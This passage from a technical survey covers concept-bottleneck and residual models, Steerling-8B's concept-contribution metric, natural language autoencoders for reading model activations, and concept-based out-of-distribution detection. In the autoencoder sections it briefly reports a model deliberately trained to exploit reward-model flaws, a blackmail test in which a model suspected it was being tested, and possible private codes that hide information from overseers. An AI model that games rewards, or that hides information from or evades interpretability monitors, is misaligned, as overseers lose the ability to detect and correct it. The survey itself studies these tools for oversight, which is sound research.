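A residual can also repeat information that the concepts already provide. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, detected this by swapping parts of the model's internal representation. They gave the predictor the true concepts, then the concepts of a randomly chosen image, and finally a random residual. These are the accuracies on CUB with per-species labels, for which the vocabulary is complete by construction:

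| Model | No swap | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Ordinary residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Linear correlations reduced | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual information reduced | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

With an ordinary residual, the model did almost as well with another bird's concepts as with the correct bird's, but it failed completely when the residual was random. It had learned to identify species through the residual, even though the listed concepts are enough. A reader looking only at the second column would miss this, because correcting the concepts still raised accuracy from 79% to 93%.

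The last two rows show attempts at *disentangling*, or training the residual not to repeat the concepts. One method removes linear correlations between the residual and the concepts but leaves nonlinear relationships. The other estimates how well an auxiliary network can predict the residual from the concepts, and trains the model to make that prediction harder. The second method worked best, but it lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points on this task and 5 on knee X-rays. Even then, replacing the residual with a random one cut accuracy from 76% to 44%, so the model still relied heavily on the residual even though the task didn't require it.

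Disentangling works better when the residual carries information that the concepts lack. Zabounidis and colleagues also used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 20 broad categories as the concepts. Each category contains five classes, so the concepts alone allow 20% accuracy. Both the ordinary model and the one disentangled by reducing mutual information reached 60%. Supplying the true category raised the ordinary model to 72% and the disentangled one to 83%. Supplying a wrong category left the ordinary model at 59% but reduced the disentangled one to 8%.

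Debot and Marra object that disentangling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to rely on its concepts. A predictor can make no use of a residual that duplicates the concepts, and a disentangled residual can still supply most of the answer. Disentangling can also do harm. In the XOR example, z₁ and z₂ depend entirely on the two concepts, so removing that dependence would leave the linear predictor unable to do the task. This last objection doesn't apply to a flexible predictor, which can do the task without z₁ and z₂. If such a predictor is combined with a disentangled residual, its use of the channel is therefore a better sign that concepts are missing.

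They also distinguish SIS from an information-based completeness score that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022:

τ = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

τ is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain, and it equals 1 when the vocabulary is complete. Debot and Marra point out that τ can be 1 even for a linear model that gives every concept a weight of zero and takes its answer from the residual. That is a good reason not to use τ to judge whether a model relies on its concepts. But τ is still the better measure of whether the vocabulary covers the task, because a model can ignore its concepts even when the vocabulary is complete.

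### When low use hides a gap

A low reading can mislead too, because training may have suppressed the channel. Kalampalikis and colleagues removed groups of concepts from CUB and retrained CREAM each time. Accuracy barely changed until they had removed more than 55% of the concepts, because the residual made up for the loss. CCI fell, but how quickly depended on the probability of switching the residual off during training. At a probability of 0.1, CCI dropped below 0.5 after roughly 40% of the concepts were removed. At 0.8, it stayed above 0.5 even with only about 10% of the concepts left. The same reduced vocabulary could therefore pass or fail depending on this probability.

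Debot and Marra's penalty has a similar effect, since a strong enough penalty will push the SIS towards 1 whatever the vocabulary contains. A developer therefore has to consider accuracy as well. If a model hardly uses its residual and still matches the accuracy of a good unrestricted model, the concepts probably cover the task. If its accuracy is lower, the penalty may have blocked information that the vocabulary lacks.

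Leakage through the concept scores can also keep the residual's use low. On the clothing task, where the true concepts allow 60% accuracy, a standard bottleneck model reached 91.2% without a residual channel because its concept scores carried the missing information. Adding a residual left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.0%, which could be mistaken for evidence that the vocabulary was complete. Rounding the concept scores, as Debot and Marra did, prevents most of this leakage.

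### Letting corrections reach the residual

In most of these designs, correcting a concept leaves the residual unchanged. If the residual contains evidence related to the wrong value, the predictor then receives inconsistent information. The *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model*, which Marcou and colleagues introduced in October 2026, updates the residual whenever a person corrects a concept.

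For each input, the model computes a mean for every concept score and every residual score, and a table of covariances describing how the scores vary together. These define a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. The model samples scores from this distribution, converts them to probabilities and then to yes-or-no values, and passes those values to a linear predictor.

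When a person corrects the concepts, the model sets their scores to s*, using the same percentiles as Koh and colleagues. It then moves the means of the residual scores from μ_r to

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (s* − μ_c)

where μ_c contains the concepts' original means, Σ_cc their covariances with one another, and Σ_rc their covariances with the residual scores. Suppose there is one concept with mean −1 and variance 2, and one residual value with mean 0, and their covariance is 1. If a correction raises the concept score to 3, the residual's mean rises to 0 + (1/2) × (3 − (−1)) = 2. At the mean score, the probability that the residual value is "yes" goes from 50% to 88%. If the covariance were zero, the residual wouldn't change.

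Training also includes Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty for errors that remain after every concept has its true value. Marcou and colleagues tested the model with 20 residual values on full and reduced vocabularies. The reduced AwA2 vocabulary has nine concepts, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". The table gives accuracy before any correction, except in the last row, where a linear predictor uses the true concept values.

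| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design without a residual | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| With a residual | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| True concepts only | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The residual channel raised accuracy by less than one percentage point with the complete vocabularies, but by 19 points with 22 bird concepts and 23 points with nine animal concepts. Here, the channel helped more when the vocabulary lacked more of what the task needed. Comparing two models that differ only in the residual channel seems more reliable than measuring how much one model uses it, because an unnecessary or duplicate residual adds little accuracy.

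The animal result is stronger evidence than the bird result. The model's 91.8% exceeds the 76.2% that the true concepts allow, so the residual must contain information that the nine concepts don't. On the bird task, the model's 68.2% is still below the 84.9% that the true concepts allow, so the residual might only have been making up for errors in detecting the 22 concepts. However, the full correction took the model above 90%, which is evidence that the residual did more than that.

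Marcou and colleagues then increased the residual from 20 values to 500. Correcting the bird concepts barely changed accuracy in the model trained without the penalty, but with the penalty it raised accuracy about as much as it had with 20 values. The models predicted the concepts about equally well, so they differed in how they used them. The penalty also mattered in Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model with 500 unnamed values. Of the five inputs it weighted most heavily for each species, the hybrid model shared an average of 4.31 with the leak-free model when trained with the penalty, but only 2.01 when trained without it.

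Marcou and colleagues acknowledge a limit to how corrections spread. A concept and a residual value can be correlated across a dataset even when their covariance for any single input is close to zero. If hook-beaked birds in a collection usually have buzzy songs, for instance, the model might capture this pattern entirely in the means it computes for each clip. Correcting the beak concept on one clip would then barely change the residual's record of the song.

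## Language models: how much of an internal state can be put into words

A bird classifier needs perhaps a hundred concepts, and a developer can check them against one kind of answer, the species. A language model does thousands of tasks, so nobody can write a short list of all the concepts it needs. Researchers instead ask how much of the model's *internal state* people can put into words. This state is the list of activations the model computes at one layer for each *token* (a word or piece of a word).

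The AI company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model designed around a fixed library of 33,732 labels. Researchers at Anthropic trained one model to describe another's internal states in ordinary sentences, without a fixed list. Readers could easily mistake each group's headline number for a measure of how much of a task human concepts cover.

### A library of 33,732 labels

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' technical report on Steerling-8B, describes how the developers made the concept library before they trained the model. They split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers and code, into 44 million short passages. An existing language model, Mistral Small, then wrote 10 to 15 tags for each passage, such as "shiny-mechanics" for a passage about a Pokémon game. This produced about 14 million distinct tags, many of them nearly synonymous.

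The developers grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. Mistral Small rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the developers discarded about 17,000 clusters with low ratings. Mistral Small named the rest, and several rounds of merging removed near-duplicates. The final library has about 33,606 labels for content, 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to AI alignment.

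To label the 1.5 trillion tokens of training text, the developers trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts. A language model rated the relevance of these labels at 2.94 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.50 for labels taken directly from the tags. Each label applies to a whole passage, and a missing label doesn't mean that the concept is absent.

The library therefore reflects what one language model tagged in a sample of text. Steerling-8B didn't exist yet, so the developers couldn't check the library against what that model computes.

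### Testing the names on people

A language model can write a fluent name for a cluster that means nothing to people, so Guide Labs tested the names on human participants. They saw the words most over-represented in passages with a given label. The over-representation, or *lift*, of a word w for a concept c is

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If a word makes up 0.2% of the text in passages about fire safety and 0.01% of all text, its lift for that concept is 20.

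In the first round, nine people saw unlabelled word lists for 100 concepts. They labelled each list themselves and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. Across 303 ratings, they judged the list favourably in 55%, as borderline in 27% and as incoherent or noisy in 17%.

In the second round, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts. They didn't know where the names came from.

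| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' library | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the library's subject tree | 2.08 |

People liked the machine-written names better than each other's, which is good evidence that the naming procedure works. But the study covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library, and a name can fit a list of words without fitting the passages they came from. The study also can't show what the library lacks, because it covered only concepts already in the library.

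### What the 84% counts

For each token, Steerling-8B splits its internal state h, a list of 4,096 numbers, into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Every labelled concept has its own learned list of 4,096 numbers, and k̂ is the sum of these lists, each weighted by how active its concept is. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 *discovered* concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever the other two parts miss.

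The model gives each candidate token y a score, its *logit*, before turning the scores into probabilities. The logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. If W_y is the list of weights for token y, the logit splits into the same three parts:

logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Guide Labs defines *concept contribution* as

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

averaged over predictions on text that the model didn't train on. The announcement of the model, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), puts the figure at over 84%. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives 85.1% at the end of the main training run and 87.6% after a further 150 billion tokens.

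The numerator in these figures counts discovered concepts together with labelled ones, so the figures don't measure coverage by the human vocabulary. The labelled share would be |k̂·W_y| divided by the same denominator. With a total of 84%, the labelled share could be anywhere from 0% to 84%. Guide Labs has released the model's weights, so outside researchers can calculate it.

The training method pushes the total up no matter how much the labels cover, because the discovered concepts learn to reproduce everything in h that the correct labels don't account for. If they did this perfectly and the model predicted the labels correctly, the residual would be zero and concept contribution would be 100%. The same would be true with an empty library, since the discovered concepts would then learn to reproduce all of h.

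In one experiment with a smaller model, the developers changed only the discovered concepts, storing them in a compressed form. Concept contribution fell from about 90% to about 80%, although the labelled vocabulary stayed the same. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design with no residual, for which concept contribution would always be 100%.

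The same problem affects comparisons between models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) lists concept contribution among four measures of interpretability that improve with more training compute. Every model in that comparison used the same library, and the rise in concept contribution could come entirely from the discovered concepts.

People can name some of the discovered concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) examines the tokens that each concept promotes most strongly. One concept covers British spellings, and another covers the word "you" in six languages. On the company's coherence score, discovered concepts cluster around 0.20 to 0.30 and labelled ones around 0.35 to 0.45, though Guide Labs says the two groups overlap substantially. The two examples suggest that some of what the library misses is easy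 to name, but an overseer who has only the original library can't use those names.

Even the labelled share could overstate what the labels explain, because a concept's activation can carry information that its label doesn't describe. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept whose activation also carries information about gender. To limit this leakage, the developers replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels for much of the training, then phased this out in the final round so that the model would learn to work from its own predictions.

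### Contributions that cancel

Concept contribution adds absolute values, but the logit adds positive and negative numbers that can cancel. Suppose the model has to complete "Share prices are expected to" and is choosing between two words. These are made-up contributions:

| Word | Labelled | Discovered | Residual | Logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rise" | +6 | −3 | +1 | 4 | 90% |
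| "fall" | +5 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 87.5% |

For both words, the labelled and discovered parts add up to 3, so the concepts give neither word an advantage. A finance label, for instance, might raise both words' scores equally. The residual alone makes "rise" the answer. If these are the only two candidates, the residual raises the probability of "rise" from 50% to 88%, yet concept contribution averages almost 89%.

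The formula can also hide the influence of individual concepts, because it adds up the contributions of all the labelled concepts before taking absolute values. If one labelled concept adds 10 to a logit and another subtracts 10, the labelled part counts as zero, even though removing either concept would change the logit by 10.

A measure that counts changed answers, such as the Sidechannel Independence Score, would detect the residual's role in this example. Guide Labs did something similar by removing the residual and running the model on standard benchmarks, and performance changed little on several of them. This is stronger evidence than the 84% figure that the model can do without its residual, but the discovered concepts were still in place. To test the human vocabulary, the developers would have to remove those concepts too and measure how much the model could still do.

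### From dictionaries to descriptions

Guide Labs had to train Steerling-8B from scratch around its library. For models that already exist, researchers have mostly used *sparse autoencoders*, which learn a large dictionary of directions and approximate each internal state as a weighted sum of a few of them. People or other models then try to name the directions. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes, autoencoders trained from different random starts find different sets of directions, so the vocabulary depends partly on chance.

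The approximation also leaves an unnamed error, the difference between the real state and the weighted sum. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used *attribution graphs* to trace how such directions combine to produce an answer. These graphs show the error as separate nodes. When much of the influence on an answer passes through these nodes, the named directions don't explain the answer.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one internal state and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* tries to compute the original state from the description alone.

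Training begins with a warm start, because a model that has never received an internal state as input writes nonsense about it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarises many snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the state at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to predict that state from the summary. The main training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the model under study on ordinary text and collect a batch of states h from one layer.
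2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions z of each state.
3. Have the reconstructor compute a state ĥ from each description.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared error |h − ĥ|², and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that give a small error.

A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting style.

The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

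FVE = 1 − E|h − ĥ|² / E|h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the average state, and E means the average over many states. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the states and h̄, and 0.15 between the states and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount.

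When the FVE is 0.7, some or all of the other 30% might still be possible to put into words. A better verbalizer might describe more of the state, a better reconstructor might recover more from the same description, and a longer description might hold more. The completeness score has the same weakness because it also depends on a trained map.

### True themes and false details

The descriptions contain many false statements. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, had another model extract the checkable claims from its descriptions, and compared those claims with the texts. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention.

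Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the FVE rose, so better reconstruction didn't make the descriptions more truthful. An overseer can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but can't check a claim about the model's internal state in the same way.

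### What the words mean to the reconstructor

The training objective doesn't require descriptions to make sense to people, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code in which, for example, "carrot" stands for French text. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by altering finished descriptions and measuring how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French caused only small drops, which didn't grow as training continued. Condensing a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions cut the FVE substantially, but both changes also remove content. The researchers conclude there is little evidence of hidden codes.

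The system's own developers ran these tests, which are good at detecting a code that depends on exact wording or order but much less able to detect one that depends on which claims the verbalizer makes. For example, the verbalizer might mention a particular Korean king whenever a state represents Korean court history in general. The reconstructor could learn to treat the name as a sign of that subject, while a person would read it as a claim that the text mentions the king. Paraphrasing or translating the verbalizer's output would keep the name, so the FVE would barely change.

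Another of their experiments suggests that something like this happens. The researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims reduced reconstruction quality the most, but deleting false claims related to the text's subject reduced it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The reconstructor apparently gets useful information from some sentences that are false as people would read them. This pattern holds on average but is noisy for individual texts.

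There is also evidence that the reconstructor uses words in their ordinary sense. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally rhymed this with "rabbit". The description of its state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed a state from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's real state. When they added the difference at a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time.

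A second edit didn't name the desired answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed the description to say that even numbers were penalized. Pushing the model's state in the corresponding direction raised the share of odd answers more than a random push did. The reconstructor evidently distinguished "reward" from "penalty" in roughly the way people do. The setting is artificial, though, and the researchers had trouble reproducing the model's original behaviour with the public version of Opus 4.6.

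### What descriptions catch and miss

Another way to test coverage is to choose a fact that the state should contain and see whether a reader can recover it from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests of this kind, and scores on them generally rose during training. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification test.

The tests also show that the FVE is a poor way to compare systems. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions were the most informative on four of the five tests. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

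In a more realistic test, an AI agent had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained the model to misbehave. It had learned about a set of supposed flaws in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and it exploited them. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate.

Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of the model's odd behaviours without seeing any of its training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had directions for individual symptoms, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting reward models, the concept that connected the behaviours and that an overseer needed.

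The natural language autoencoder succeeded at a layer just before the middle of the network. Descriptions from a later layer, two-thirds of the way through, often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Good coverage of one layer therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage of the whole model.

Descriptions can also miss something that the model itself writes down. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. This suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own text, partly because the researchers described only 50 randomly chosen tokens from each long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

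### Why variance explained is not task coverage

The FVE gives most weight to whatever varies most in the internal state, which may have little to do with the answer. Suppose a state contains just two numbers. The first is +10 if a document is about medicine and −10 if it is about law. The second is +1 if the user allows the model to share the document and −1 if the user forbids it. The four combinations are equally common, and the model has to decide whether to share the document.

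The average state is (0, 0), and every state has a squared distance of 10² + 1² = 101 from it. One description reports only the subject, and another only the permission. The reconstructor recovers the reported number and sets the other to zero.

| Description | Squared error | FVE | Correct decisions from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A medical document" or "a legal document" | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |
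| "Sharing allowed" or "sharing forbidden" | 100 | 0.01 | 100% |

The first description explains 99% of the variance but is useless for the decision, so its completeness score for this task would be 0. The second description would score 1. At an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, the unexplained variance is 20 to 40 times as large as the 1% that decides the answer here.

Averaging over many texts makes the problem worse. If only one document in a thousand came with a sharing restriction, descriptions that always omitted the restriction would lose almost no FVE, even though those documents might be the ones an overseer cares about.

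How much the lost part matters depends on how strongly later layers respond to it, as in the bound from Kůr and colleagues. A developer could test this, as with the completeness score, by replacing the real state with the reconstruction and checking whether the answers to a particular task change.

The rhyming experiment shows why this test needs a control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the state of Opus 4.6 outright with one reconstructed from the deliberately wrong "mouse" description, and the model's behaviour didn't change. The model may have stored its plan at other tokens or layers. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where earlier work had located the plan. An unchanged answer is therefore evidence for a description only if a state reconstructed from a wrong description, inserted in the same place, would have changed the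 answer.

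## Detecting single inputs that the vocabulary does not cover

Most of the tests so far give a vocabulary one score for a whole population of inputs. A vocabulary that covers 999 of 1,000 inputs will score almost perfectly, but that score does not help an overseer who is examining the remaining input.

Suppose a wildlife park uses cameras to identify its animals and to decide whether one needs a vet. The training pictures show horses, tigers and giant pandas. The vocabulary covers body features, such as hooves, manes and stripes, and signs of injury, such as limping. Then four new pictures arrive:

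| Picture | What is new | Can the vocabulary describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| A zebra | The category | Yes: hooves, mane, stripes |
| A horse with a wire snare around its leg | A concept | No: it has no concept for the snare |
| A horse in a striped rug | A combination of known concepts | Yes: hooves, mane, stripes |
| A horse seen through a wet lens | Nothing | Yes: hooves, mane |

Only the snare is a concept missing from the vocabulary, and a detector could flag every zebra without flagging any snare. A detector that looks for unusual combinations of concept values would flag the zebra and the horse in the rug, though it might be unable to tell them apart. It would pass the snared horse, because a horse standing still with wire around its leg has the same concept values as any other horse. A detector that compares whole pictures would probably flag the wet lens, but it could also pass the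 snare, which covers only a few pixels.

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) sorts unfamiliar inputs into two kinds. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but their relationship to the labels stays the same, as when a classifier trained on dogs sitting on grass sees a dog in a raincoat. In a *semantic shift*, that relationship changes, as when a classifier for cats and dogs sees a fox. This division depends on the labels, not the concepts, so the dog in the raincoat is a covariate shift whether or not the vocabulary has a concept for raincoats.

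### Scores, thresholds and error rates

*Open-set detection* means deciding whether an input belongs to none of the categories a system is meant to recognise. Researchers call such inputs *out-of-distribution*. A typical detector gives each input x a score S(x), which tends to be higher for familiar inputs, and flags x if S(x) is below a threshold γ.

The usual measure of a detector is its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one:

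AUROC = P(S(familiar) > S(unfamiliar))

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. If three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar input scores higher in five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many errors a detector makes at the threshold in use. The *false-positive rate at 95% detection* (FPR95) is the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Some papers instead use the name for the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

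Research on open-set recognition goes back to at least 2012. In 2017, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple baseline that scores each input by the classifier's highest class probability. ODIN (2018) rescales those probabilities and slightly alters each input to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The Mahalanobis detector, also from 2018, measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for the nearest class, scaled by how much activations vary within classes overall. The energy detector (2020) combines the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. These detectors use a classifier's activations or outputs, and none of them explains in words why it flagged an input.

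### Most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 80% of them along with 5% of ordinary inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and misses the other 20. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct.

If 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, 64% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Its AUROC would not change, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. With 1% unfamiliar inputs, the detector could flag only about 0.8% of ordinary inputs for half of its alarms to be right.

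Even fewer alarms come from inputs that contain a concept missing from the vocabulary. If a quarter of the unfamiliar inputs contain one, and the detector catches them as often as other unfamiliar inputs, they cause only about 3.5% of alarms.

### Explaining an alarm with concepts

An overseer who gets many false alarms needs a quick way to see what caused each one. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, measure how well a set of concepts can account for a detector's decisions. Their *detection completeness* adapts the original completeness score by replacing accuracy with AUROC:

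detection completeness = (AUROC_concepts − 0.5) / (AUROC_model − 0.5)

AUROC_model is the detector's normal AUROC. AUROC_concepts is the highest AUROC the detector can achieve on activations that a trained map has rebuilt from the concept scores.

Choi and colleagues tested the measure on a classifier that recognises 50 kinds of animal with 92% accuracy, using scenes from the Places365 dataset as the unfamiliar pictures. They started with concepts found by Yeh and colleagues' method, which uses only the classifier. Those concepts scored 0.977 for completeness on the animals, but only 0.774 for detection completeness with the 2017 baseline and 0.671 with the energy detector. Concepts that are nearly complete for a task can therefore lose much of the information that a detector uses to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

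Choi and colleagues then learned new concepts with two extra training terms. One rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, and the other penalises any change in the detector's scores. Detection completeness for the 2017 baseline rose from 0.774 to 0.947, and completeness for the classifier rose to 0.994.

Their second measure, *concept separability*, is how far apart the accepted and flagged inputs are in their concept scores. For a single concept, it is the squared difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the total variation within the groups. Concepts can have high detection completeness but low separability if the two groups have similar averages and only a trained map can tell them apart, in which case a person comparing the scores would see little difference. Training for separability alone raised detection completeness only to 0.814, while training for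 both raised it to 0.960.

The concepts can make a detector's mistakes easier to understand. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture from the scenes dataset as a collie and the energy detector accepted it as familiar. The picture's score for "furry dog skin" was as high as a real collie's, and the picture did contain fur.

Detection completeness measures how well the concepts preserve a detector's performance, whether good or bad, so a detector that never notices snares could score 1. The result also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the developer chooses, and scenes are probably easier to distinguish from animals than a new species would be.

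### When corrections fail on unfamiliar inputs

After an alarm, a person might try to help the model by correcting its concept values. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that this often fails with models that pass extra information to the predictor alongside the concepts.

Adding random specks to test pictures made the models much less accurate, even though the specks affected at most 10% of the values in each picture and a person could still recognise the concepts. On bird pictures, a concept embedding model with a quarter of the usual 112 concepts was right 74.4% of the time without specks and 24.1% of the time when they affected 5% of the values.

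In a standard bottleneck model, correcting every concept gave the same accuracy on noisy pictures as on clean ones, because no information from the picture then reaches the predictor. The concept embedding model remained much less accurate on noisy pictures even after every concept was corrected. Its embeddings still contained information from the picture, and for a noisy picture this information was unlike anything the predictor was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*.

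They propose a standard for corrections on any kind of input. After a person corrects some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only those concepts' values. Otherwise, the rest of the model's information is making its predictions less accurate.

Their own model, MixCEM, comes closer to this standard by reducing the extra information when the concept predictions are uncertain. Each concept has one fixed embedding for "present" and another for "absent". The model adds a residual r(x), which it computes from the picture:

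embedding = fixed part + (1 − H(p̂)) × r(x)

Here p̂ is the model's probability that the concept is present, and H(p̂) is the entropy of that prediction in bits. The model keeps 92% of the residual when p̂ is 0.99, 12% when it is 0.7, and none when it is 0.5.

This helps because the models' concept predictions were much less certain on noisy pictures. With nine animal concepts, MixCEM was up to about 48% more accurate than the concept embedding model on noisy pictures after corrections. It also responded better to corrections on blurred and low-resolution pictures. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that poisoning can persist if a picture is so distorted that even an expert can't recognise a concept to correct it.

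Most of these experiments use unusual pictures that contain nothing new, like the wet lens. Concept uncertainty is less useful for detecting the snare, because the horse's hooves and mane are clearly visible. The model could be certain about every listed concept and let almost all of the residual through.

### A rule learner that names the unusual concept

*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) predicts the answer from concept scores using learned rules, such as "if the animal has hooves and a mane, it is a horse". Each rule applies to an input with a strength φ between 0 and 1. The rule divides a share φ of its weight among the classes, in proportion to its training examples in each class, and assigns the remaining 1 − φ to "ignorance", which favours no class.

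If a rule applies with strength 0.8 and 90% of its training examples were horses, it gives 0.72 to "horse", 0.08 to the other classes and 0.20 to ignorance. The model combines the rules that apply to an input, and it can abstain if too much ignorance remains.

The method has two ways to detect unfamiliar inputs. One reduces a rule's strength when a value that the rule tests lies outside the range in its training examples. On ordinary tabular data, using ignorance as the score detected inputs outside the training range with an AUROC of 98.6%, compared with 23.2% without the range check. But this check would miss the zebra, because the horse rule tests only hooves and mane, and the zebra's values for both are normal for a horse.

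The other check uses the concepts that a rule doesn't test. For each of these, the model stores the average and standard deviation of the scores among the rule's training examples. Suppose horses have an average score of 0.05 for stripes, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A zebra that scores 0.95 is nine standard deviations above the average, so the model can flag the picture and name "stripes" as the reason.

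To test this on new categories, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez removed a fifth of the classes at a time from the training data for both the concept detectors and the rules. They compared the rule learner with standard detectors that used the same concept scores. One of these, nearest-neighbour distance, measures how far an input lies from the most similar training examples. In the table, "unseen classes rejected" uses a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

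| Dataset and method | AUROC | Unseen classes rejected | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds, rule learner | 68.2% | 10.2% | 82.3% |
| CUB birds, nearest-neighbour distance | 70.5% | 13.6% | 74.3% |
| AwA2 animals, rule learner | 86.2% | 57.2% | 75.8% |
| AwA2 animals, nearest-neighbour distance | 88.2% | 53.2% | 54.3% |

On the animals, the rule learner rejected slightly more of the unseen classes at this threshold, but to catch 95% of them it would have to flag about three-quarters of the familiar animals. Both methods did poorly on the birds, probably because a new bird species often has nearly the same body features as a known one. If 1% of bird pictures showed unseen species, only about 2% of the pictures the rule learner flagged would be of unseen species.

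A classifier's uncertainty can be an even weaker signal. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez held out classes from tabular datasets, the entropy of a classifier's class probabilities gave an AUROC of 54.2%, close to guessing, while the rule learner reached 77.7%.

### Describing unknown objects with shared concepts

The rule learner gives one answer per picture. An *open-world object detector* has to find every object in a picture, label those in known categories and mark the others as "unknown". Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the Unknown*, built one that divides its representation of each region of a picture into three groups of concepts:

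- *Discriminative* concepts separate the known categories from one another.
- *Shared* concepts, such as "has wheels", apply to several known categories and may also apply to unknown objects.
- *Background* concepts describe the surroundings, so a region that they describe badly may contain an object.

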